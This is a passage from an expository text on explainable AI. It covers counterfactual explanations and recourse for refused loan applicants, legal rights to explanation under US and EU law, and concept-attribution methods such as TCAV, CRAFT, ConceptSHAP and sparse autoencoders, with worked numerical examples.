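A causal counterfactual describes what else would have been different about the applicant if, for example, they had taken another job. Barocas and colleagues use almost the same example, in which someone who needs a higher income may find a better-paid job, but the move resets their years in the job to zero. In the loan model, a new job at £65,000 gives a score of −0.2, so the lender refuses again. The new job would need to pay £70,000. If the applicant instead stays and gets a raise of £2,000 a year, income and years in the job rise together, and they qualify after six years, with an income of only £52,000.

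Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed computing advice from causal counterfactuals. Their method requires a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its causes and a term for everything unmeasured about the person. It calculates the unmeasured terms from the person's actual values, sets the variables that an action would change, and recalculates every variable that depends on them. It searches for the action that leads to approval with the least effort, instead of the nearest input that would be approved.

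In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which makes $200,000. The ordinary counterfactual holds savings fixed, so the salary has to rise to $100,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + u, where u is $2,500 for this applicant. A salary of $85,000 then brings savings of $28,000 and a total of $225,000, so the ordinary counterfactual overstates the salary needed by $15,000.

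Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020) that no method can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations, which a lender rarely has.

### Recourse

Recourse is an action a person can take that would change the decision. The counterfactual gave the law student whose predicted grade depended on race an explanation but no recourse. The declined applicant can't undo a missed payment, though waiting might work if the lender counts only recent ones.

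Recourse also depends on timing. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit applicant who needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is better. If the applicant needs credit now and has a better-paid job on offer, the explanation should mention income, provided the new job pays enough to offset the lost years in the current one. Applicants in these two situations may submit identical forms, so a distance computed from the forms cannot be used to determine which advice suits which person.

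### The argument for explaining without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, without having to understand the model. Their argument is attractive because a counterfactual seems to give a refused applicant the reason and the remedy they need, by naming the features that mattered and the change that would have been enough. Software can find the counterfactual by querying the model, however complicated it is, so the lender can keep its trade secrets.

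Barocas and colleagues accept that lenders can produce such explanations but dispute their usefulness. They argue that the explanations are useful only under four assumptions: a change in a feature corresponds to an action; the training data can put different features on a common scale; the features matter only to this decision; and the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. The example of the new job at £65,000 violates the first assumption.

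The common scale is arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with £5,000 of income, and a competitor's with £10,000. This can reverse the advice even if the two models are identical. With the missed payment held fixed, the nearest counterfactual for the declined applicant was ten more years in the job. If the typical spread in income were £15,000 instead of £10,000, the nearest counterfactual would be £25,000 more income. Neither spread reflects which change is easier for this applicant.

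The feature that best explains a decision can also differ from the one the applicant can change. Compared with someone who barely qualified, the declined applicant is hurt most by the missed payment, but a lender that offers only actionable counterfactuals would never mention it because the applicant can't undo it. Barocas and colleagues worry about more serious omissions. If a decision depended largely on race, advice about income could persuade someone that the result was within their control, when they needed grounds for a complaint. This seems the most damaging objection, because making the advice more actionable doesn't answer it and can make the counterfactual a worse explanation of the decision.

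People also make decisions for reasons unrelated to credit. An applicant might take a new job for its health insurance, whatever the effect on their credit score. If the explanation told them only to raise their income and reduce their debt, they may not know that years in the job also affect the score.

A model is monotonic in a feature if moving that feature in the recommended direction always helps. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model without this property, which favours applicants with two to four years in a job but not those with five or more. An applicant who is advised to stay in a job longer, but waits too long, is refused again. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving loans, so a counterfactual that shows how to get a high-interest loan may not show how to get a cheaper one. The lender chooses which loan to explain, and may choose the one that earns it the most money.

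The usual proposal is to ask applicants about their constraints, or to give them several counterfactuals and let them choose. Barocas and colleagues see a problem with both. To give good tailored advice, the lender might need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans. People share such information with their lawyers, who must act in their clients' interest, but lenders usually have no such duty to applicants.

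Offering more counterfactuals reveals more of the model. The three in the loan table all lie on the decision boundary, and three points determine a plane. An applicant who knew that the model was linear could recover the whole decision rule from them. Recovering a neural network would take far more queries, but a lender that wants secrecy still has a reason to keep the list short.

### Retraining

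Acting on a counterfactual takes time, and lenders routinely retrain their models. A recession may change who repays, and borrowers may change their behaviour in response to the explanations, which changes the data for the next model. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the current model would reject them.

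Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, instead look for a counterfactual that should survive retraining:

min over x′, max over δ in Δ: λ × loss(f_θ+δ(x′), y′) + d(x, x′)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Δ for the set of changes to them that retraining might plausibly make. The inner step finds the change that is worst for the applicant, and the outer step finds the nearest input that still does well under that change. In the loan model, £65,000 is enough if the model stays the same. If the constant might fall from −2 to −2.2, the applicant needs £70,000. If the weight on income might also fall from 0.04 to 0.035, they need £80,000.

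Robustness makes recourse harder for everyone, including people whose lender never changes its model. It also protects only against the changes in Δ, which may not include those caused by a severe recession. It seems fairer for the lender to promise to honour the counterfactual until a set date, since the lender decides when to retrain and can price the risk.

### Manipulated and unequal recourse

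The lender so far has been honest, but a dishonest one could train a model to mislead anyone who audits it with counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained such models by exploiting the local minima that can trap a gradient search. Searches starting from real applicants' data reached counterfactuals that required similar amounts of change for two groups. After a small, specific alteration to the starting input, the search found a counterfactual that required much less change for members of the favoured group. An auditor would see equal treatment, while anyone who knew the alteration could get the easier recourse. In experiments on loan and violent-crime data, the alteration reduced the required change by a factor of up to 20 for some subgroups.

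Exact methods should resist this attack where they are fast enough to use, but an applicant has no say in which method the lender chooses.

Recourse can be unequal without bad intent. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two people with similar finances whom a model refuses a loan. One is told to earn 10,000 more, and the other to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. The paper defines individual fairness as similar counterfactuals for similar people. Group fairness means that recourse works equally often for each group (equal effectiveness) and gives each a similar number of options (equal choice of recourse). A hybrid version requires both individual and group fairness. Ezzeddine and colleagues train a counterfactual generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for fairness as well as for validity, proximity and realism.

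Ezzeddine and colleagues report that their method achieved both kinds of fairness on three benchmark datasets while preserving the quality of the counterfactuals. But the method changes only the explanations, not the model. If women need a larger raise than men to change a model's decision, giving both the same advice means telling some men to get a larger raise than they need or telling some women to get one that is too small. Ezzeddine and colleagues intend the method for a model that is already fair, and they cite earlier work proving that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness. If the model is unfair, explanations that look fair could make the unfairness even harder to detect.

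### What people learn from counterfactuals

Many researchers assume that counterfactuals help because people naturally think in "what if" terms. Kuhl and colleagues cite a review that found only about a third of studies of counterfactual explanations had tested them on users. Their own experiment compared the closest counterfactuals with realistic ones, and they expected the realistic ones to work better.

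Participants played an online game in which they fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. Plant 2 helped only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw counterfactuals restricted to cases in the training data.

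Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and kept 74 after checks for inattention, with 40 in the closest group and 34 in the realistic group. The closest group ended with larger packs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and then 1.10 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly over the whole game, and they rated the explanations about equally helpful.

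When players were asked afterwards which of the five plants mattered, the closest group classified an average of 2.85 correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. The realistic group classified 3.21 correctly, which was better than guessing. So the players who did best in the game were no better at stating the rule. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change to one's own choice is easier to learn from than a larger one. That explanation is reasonable, but the game is weak evidence about lending. Players had no idea what aliens eat, so they could not tell a realistic diet from an unrealistic one, whereas most loan applicants would recognise an impossible income. The checks also removed 16 people from the realistic group but only 10 from the closest group.

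Evidence on whether counterfactuals help at all is mixed. In a separate study with the same game, Kuhl and colleagues found that the closest counterfactuals were better than no explanation. They also describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues, with abstract features labelled A, B and C, in which "what if" explanations did no better than none. Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people, reported in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains*. Participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations such as "because you asked for a high amount", but predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with them, so people's ratings of an explanation are evidently a poor guide to what they have learned from it. When participants made their own decisions, counterfactuals improved accuracy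 more than causal explanations did.

### Legal duties to explain

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required lenders in the United States to give refused applicants the principal reasons, in practice no more than four, but not counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods that the official commentary suggests for finding these reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people at or slightly above the pass mark or of all applicants.

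These are in effect feature attributions with two different reference inputs, which gave different reasons for the declined applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason because the lender needn't say whether it was too short or too long, or by how much.

In the European Union, scholars disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Goodman and Flaxman claimed that the regulation created a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that only a recital, part of the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. The binding text, in Article 15(1)(h), requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system.

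The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, among other things.

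The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The words "actually applied" appear to require that the explanation be faithful. CK's case shows why this matters, because someone refused for a bad score can't use an explanation of a good one, however clear it is.

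The ruling is more cautious about counterfactuals than some summaries suggest. In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This permits such an explanation but does not require it, and the formal answer at the end of the judgment does not mention it. Paragraph 61 also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. A counterfactual about income alone probably would not be enough on its own, because it would leave the declined applicant unaware of the other two features.

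A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This partly addresses the worry about disclosing the model, since an official can check an explanation against the model without making the model public. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

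Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions that adversely affect a person, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. But FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the same amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, those rules start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

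## Concept attribution: finding concepts inside a model and scoring their influence

A refused loan applicant can understand an explanation based on the model's inputs, such as income and missed payments. But an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and knowing that one pixel raised the score by 0.003 tells a person little. A heat map groups these scores into regions, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to a region's shape, colour, texture or meaning. Text has a milder form of this problem. A high score for "cold" in a film review doesn't show whether the model connected the word with the weather or the acting.

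Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argue in *CRAFT* that heat maps show which parts of an image influence a model's output, but not which concepts the model detects there. In their example, a standard network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A heat map that highlighted the astronaut's legs would explain little. Their method traced the label to two concepts they call "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to shovel snow.

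Heat maps may not even show people which part of an image mattered to a network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, some of them wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. Fifty people used heat maps to judge whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The caption had its own part of the image, so the heat maps failed to communicate location, which they are supposed to do well.

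### Concept directions and TCAV

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user picks a concept and a class, such as stripes and zebras, and then:

1. collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, neither of which need come from the training data;
2. runs the network on both sets and records the activations at one layer, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next;
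3. fits a linear classifier that separates the striped activations from the random ones;
4. takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scales it to length 1;
5. computes, for each zebra photograph, how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along this vector;
6. counts the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

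The vector v is the concept activation vector, or concept direction. If f(x) stands for the activations of photograph x and h for the part of the network that turns activations into the class score, the rate of change is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim as ε → 0 of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Heat maps use gradients too, but with respect to pixels. Here the gradient is with respect to activations, and multiplying it by v gives a single number, the photograph's sensitivity to the concept. The TCAV score for class k is then

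TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

A TCAV score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. At the last layer of most classifiers, the class score is a linear function of the activations, so every image has the same gradient and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

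The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether a layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues' classifiers detected colours accurately at every layer, but detected people and objects more accurately at later layers. A layer may encode a concept that the rest of the network does not use, so TCAV also needs the derivative.

Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image networks, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons. They also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted to reduce the weight of aneurysms for grade 1, a specific correction that a heat map would not have suggested.

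Any two sets of photographs produce a direction, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. This testing procedure eliminated a high score for the dots concept in the zebra class at one layer.

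The concept photographs stay the same in every run, so a meaningless set could give consistent scores and pass the test. A stricter test would also run with random photographs in place of the concept examples, and require the real concept's scores to differ from those of the random concepts.

### What counting signs hides

Suppose a layer has only two units. Their average activations are 4 and 5 for striped photographs and 1 and 1 for random ones. The simplest linear classifier uses the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which becomes the direction (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The table shows five zebra photographs and includes a slightly different direction for comparison.

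| Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.6** |
| **Mean sensitivity** | **0.22** | **0.34** |

Four of the five sensitivities along (0.6, 0.8) are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The mean is only 0.22 because the one negative value is larger in magnitude than any of the positive ones. If the gradient (0, −1) were (0, −3), the mean would fall to −0.1, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. A concept can therefore have a high score even when its average effect is weak or negative.

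Signs are also unstable. A different sample of random photographs could easily tilt the direction by 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6). One small sensitivity would then change sign, and the TCAV score would fall to 0.6 even though the mean sensitivity would rise.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied this instability for images, tables, text and vision-language models. They proved that the variance of the concept direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because some images have a sensitivity so close to zero that even a tiny error in the direction flips the sensitivity's sign. They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which divides the variance by s for s independent runs.

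Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Fewer examples per run make each direction noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. If an image's true sensitivity is twice the standard deviation of the noise when one run uses all the examples, then under their Gaussian model the image counts as positive 98% of the time. Splitting the examples into four runs doubles the noise in each, and the figure drops to 84%.

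They propose using all the examples for one direction and replacing each yes/no vote with a graded one:

α-TCAV = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κ S(xᵢ) / τᵢ)

Here m is the number of images and τᵢ is the standard deviation of image i's sensitivity due to noise in the direction. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ sets how sharply Φ rises. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming Gaussian noise and no prior preference for either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score matches the expected result of averaging s runs, and its variance is no higher than that of the average. With a very large κ, the score is effectively ordinary TCAV.

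If each component of (0.6, 0.8) has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the five votes at κ = 1 become 1.00, 1.00, 0.76, 0.00 and 0.81, for a score of 0.71. The doubtful image no longer counts as a full vote. Changing the gradient (0, −1) to (0, −3) would leave the score at 0.71, because tripling a gradient triples both the sensitivity and its noise. So α-TCAV corrects for uncertain signs but does not measure the size of the effect. Reporting the mean sensitivity as well would show that size, at least for comparing concepts within one layer.

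In experiments with ten attributes of birds and ten species, the version that matches averaging had the lowest variance, while the ranking of concepts hardly changed. The choice of examples could change the scores considerably. An attribute such as a yellow belly is more common in some species than in others, so a direction fitted to all birds with the attribute partly represents those species, and adjusting for noise cannot correct this. Schnoor and colleagues also averaged comparisons made within each species, which often gave a different share of positive sensitivities.

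### Clusters of image patches: ACE

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Other methods search for concepts in the activations and return unnamed groups of examples, which people then have to interpret.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE starts with about 50 images of one class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs the network on it and records the activations at one layer. K-means clustering then groups segments with similar activations, and ACE discards segments that are far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept, and its importance is its TCAV score. ACE can use different methods to find each concept's direction. *FastCAV*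 (2025), which uses averages instead of a fitted classifier, gave the most important ACE concepts similar scores (0.78 against 0.73).

For basketball photographs, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. An analyst using TCAV might never have thought to test jerseys.

Thirty people spotted the segment that didn't belong with the others 99% of the time, slightly more often than they did for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less when asked to describe a cluster in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The cluster alone doesn't show which description is right, and the difference could matter to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use.

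Fel and colleagues point out that ACE assigns each segment to exactly one concept, so a striped leg has to count as either stripes or a leg. ACE also fills the space around a segment with a fixed value, which may affect the activations.

### Matrix factorisation: ICE and CRAFT

Matrix factorisation lets one part of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. In ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations; Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the user chooses a class, a set of its images and the number of concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe the calculation. ICE stacks the activations at every location in every image into a matrix Z, with one row per location, and looks for matrices H and U without negative entries that minimise

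‖Z − HᵀU‖²

Each row of U is a concept direction, and H contains the amount of each concept at each location. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts can only add to one another.

Suppose the layer has three units and ICE has found the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). An image with average activations of (4, 3, 3) contains 2 units of the first concept and 1 of the second. If the classifier's weights on the layer's three units are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, each unit of the first concept adds 1.2 to the class score and each unit of the second subtracts 0.1. The two concepts therefore contribute 2.4 and −0.1, which add up to the 2.3 that the classifier computes before adding its constant.

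The contributions add up exactly to the score here because the concepts reproduce the activations exactly. For a real image, the concepts only approximate the activations, so the contributions add up to the score for the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones. ICE shows the user heat maps of where each concept occurs and images that contain a lot of it, and the user names the concept. According to *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), Zhang and colleagues found that people could interpret ICE's concepts more easily than ACE's in tests.

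Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This objection is hard to reconcile with Kůr and colleagues' account, in which all locations share the same directions.

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) applies the same kind of factorisation to random crops of images. It uses the images that the model assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because using only correctly classified ones would hide the model's mistakes. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which can split the concept into simpler ones. It also traces each concept back to pixels, so a user sees separate heat maps for "dirt" and "ski pants".

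To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where M₋ᵢ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. It is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept i varies. This includes effects that depend on other concepts, which a derivative at one point can miss. But the index has no sign. Two concepts that contribute 2.4 and −2.4 to a linear score would each get 0.5, though one supports the class and the other opposes it.

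Fel and colleagues tested whether knowing "what" a model sees helps people predict its outputs on new images. Each score below is the accuracy of people given explanations divided by the accuracy of people given none, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients (heat map) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
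| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people a lot on the husky and wolf task, which was to detect a biased model, but it was barely better than plain gradients on the leaf task. On the fox task, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation. ACE scored below Grad-CAM on all three tasks, so concepts are not always more informative than heat maps.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

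A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what a model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts can recover:

η = (best accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Completeness measures how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts preserves. To calculate it, researchers compute how closely the activations for each part of the input align with each concept direction and set low values to zero. They then train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations, which the rest of the original model processes as usual. A completeness of 1 means that the model loses no accuracy when it uses these reconstructed activations.

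Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the output, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but both together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could easily miss their joint influence. Among inputs with an output of 1, increasing a concept raises the output if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present. Both concepts therefore have a TCAV score of 0.5 in a smooth version of the model, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which normally means no consistent influence.

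ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley formula to divide the completeness among the concepts, with η(S) in place of the model's output for a set of known features. In this example, each concept gets 0.5. The concepts are directions that an optimiser chooses to maximise completeness. Extra terms in the objective keep each direction close to a group of similar input parts and far from the other directions.

On a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy. Users would have to name each concept from its typical phrases and frequent words, such as "worst" and "awful" for one and "not" and "doesn't" for another. The four ConceptSHAP scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90, although in theory they should add up to the completeness of 0.97.

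The "not" concept had the highest ConceptSHAP score, but the "worst" concept changed the output more. Adding phrases typical of the "worst" concept to reviews lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the "not" concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the "not" concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the "worst" concept misses. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to recover the model's accuracy, which can differ from how much it changes the output.

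High completeness also doesn't guarantee agreement with the model, since a predictor could reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Kůr and colleagues instead compare the outputs directly and prove that

error of the best predictor from the concepts ≤ error after reconstruction ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how badly the concepts reproduce the activations, and L is the greatest rate at which the output can change with the activations. With L = 10 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the typical error in the output is at most 1. When many layers follow the activations, L can be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

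### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mainly on language models, can find many more concepts than a layer has units. An encoder turns the activations z into a list of non-negative numbers vᵢ, one per concept, and a decoder adds up the concept directions dᵢ in those amounts. Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

‖z − Σᵢ vᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ vᵢ

The penalty λ makes most of the amounts zero for any one input, so each input has a short description even if the full list contains thousands of concepts. Researchers usually call these concepts "features", which can be confused with features of the input.

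The penalty also shrinks the measured amounts. If z contains 3 units of a single direction of length 1, the best v minimises (3 − v)² + λv, which gives v = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the measured amount is 2.5 instead of 3, and any amount below 0.5 is measured as 0. Weak concepts can therefore disappear from the explanation even if the model uses them.

Occlusion scores a concept by setting its amount to zero, decoding, and running the rest of the network. Insertion starts with all amounts at zero and restores only that concept. A third method multiplies the concept's amount by the gradient, which avoids the extra runs. Kůr and colleagues prove that all three give the same contributions, and that these add up correctly, if the rest of the computation is linear apart from a constant. Otherwise they can disagree badly. For example, if the output is v₁ × v₂ and both amounts are 1, occlusion gives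 each concept a contribution of 1 and insertion gives each 0, and neither pair adds up to the output of 1.

A person, or often another language model, reads the passages in which each concept is most strongly present and then names the concept. A name that fits those passages may be wrong for the many others in which the concept is only weakly present.

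## Whether a concept explanation reflects what the model uses

Researchers can often detect a concept in a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, one that outputs 1 if a photograph contains stripes and 0 if not, and another that does the same for grass. If the network's zebra score is twice the output of the stripes unit, researchers can tell from the grass unit whether a photograph contains grass, but adding grass never changes the score.

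A derivative should show this, because the gradient of the zebra score is (2, 0) and the grass unit lies along (0, 1), which makes the sensitivity to grass 0. But TCAV estimates the grass direction from example photographs, where grass and stripes often appear together because zebras live on grassland. Suppose 80% of the photographs with grass contain stripes and 5% of those without grass do. The average activations are then (0.8, 1) and (0.05, 0), and their difference, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). Every photograph has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 along this direction, so grass gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. The direction also passes an accuracy check, because photographs with grass measure at least 0.8 along it and photographs without grass measure at most 0.6.

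A better classifier would find (0, 1) here. But in a real network the grass signal would be noisy, so even the best classifier would use stripes as extra evidence of grass. A probe is a classifier that detects a concept in activations. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) cites simple examples by Geiger and colleagues showing that probes cannot reliably explain what causes a model's behaviour.

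### How concept directions mislead

The grass direction is entangled with stripes, meaning it partly represents both. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced the same effect in trained networks using Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on a version in which any shape could be any colour, and a second on a version in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", to which colour is irrelevant, red had a high TCAV score only in the second network.

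That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. The accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but red may still have added to the score, since every red shape in the training data was a triangle.

A concept's direction can also mean different things at different layers. Let f be the computation between two layers and a the activations at the earlier one. Two directions v₁ and v₂ have the same effect on the model if

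f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every a

For a smooth f, Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats at intervals of exactly v₁, which is improbable in a trained network. In Elements, crosses appeared to count towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, though probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both layers. They also tested a standard image network on 16 concepts and six classes. For 14% of the concept-class pairs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about whether the concept helped or hurt. Testing several layers reveals such conflicts but doesn't resolve them.

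A concept direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. In a convolutional network, each activation belongs to a location in the image, so a direction fitted to photographs with stripes on the left mostly measures stripes on the left. A user who collects photographs with the striped object always in the middle may get a similarly narrow concept without noticing. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the size of the direction's components at each location. They also used position-specific concepts to test a network. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" had a high score, while "stripes on the right" often did no better than random directions, which correctly showed that the network's response depended on position.

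The choice of example photographs can greatly change an explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted TCAV directions for 32 concepts to each. The directions detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A layer with hundreds of units has room for many different directions that all detect a concept, so good detection doesn't show which of them the model uses, if any.

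A simpler method, which predicts the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image, was just as unstable. It explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when used with ADE20k, but by plaything and road when used with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, but few datasets have concept labels.

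They also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while its five most important concepts ranged from 39.9 for toilet to 9.6 for screen door. This suggests that a network doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising these concepts. The evidence is not conclusive, because weak evidence for several fixtures could add up to strong evidence for a bathroom.

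Even a correct explanation can be too long to use. Some methods draw on more than a thousand concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups each got a list of concepts, with 8 in one group, 16 in another and 32 in the third. They marked which concepts they saw in an image and then predicted which of four classes the model would choose. The fourth group made the same prediction from ten example images per class.

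| Explanation | Time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. That limit comes from participants' stated preferences, since only 6% chose 64 concepts when offered a range. Accuracy was about the same with 8 to 32 concepts, and nobody attempted the task with more. The stronger argument for short lists is that the longer ones took people more than twice as long and brought no benefit.

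### Testing the explanation against the output

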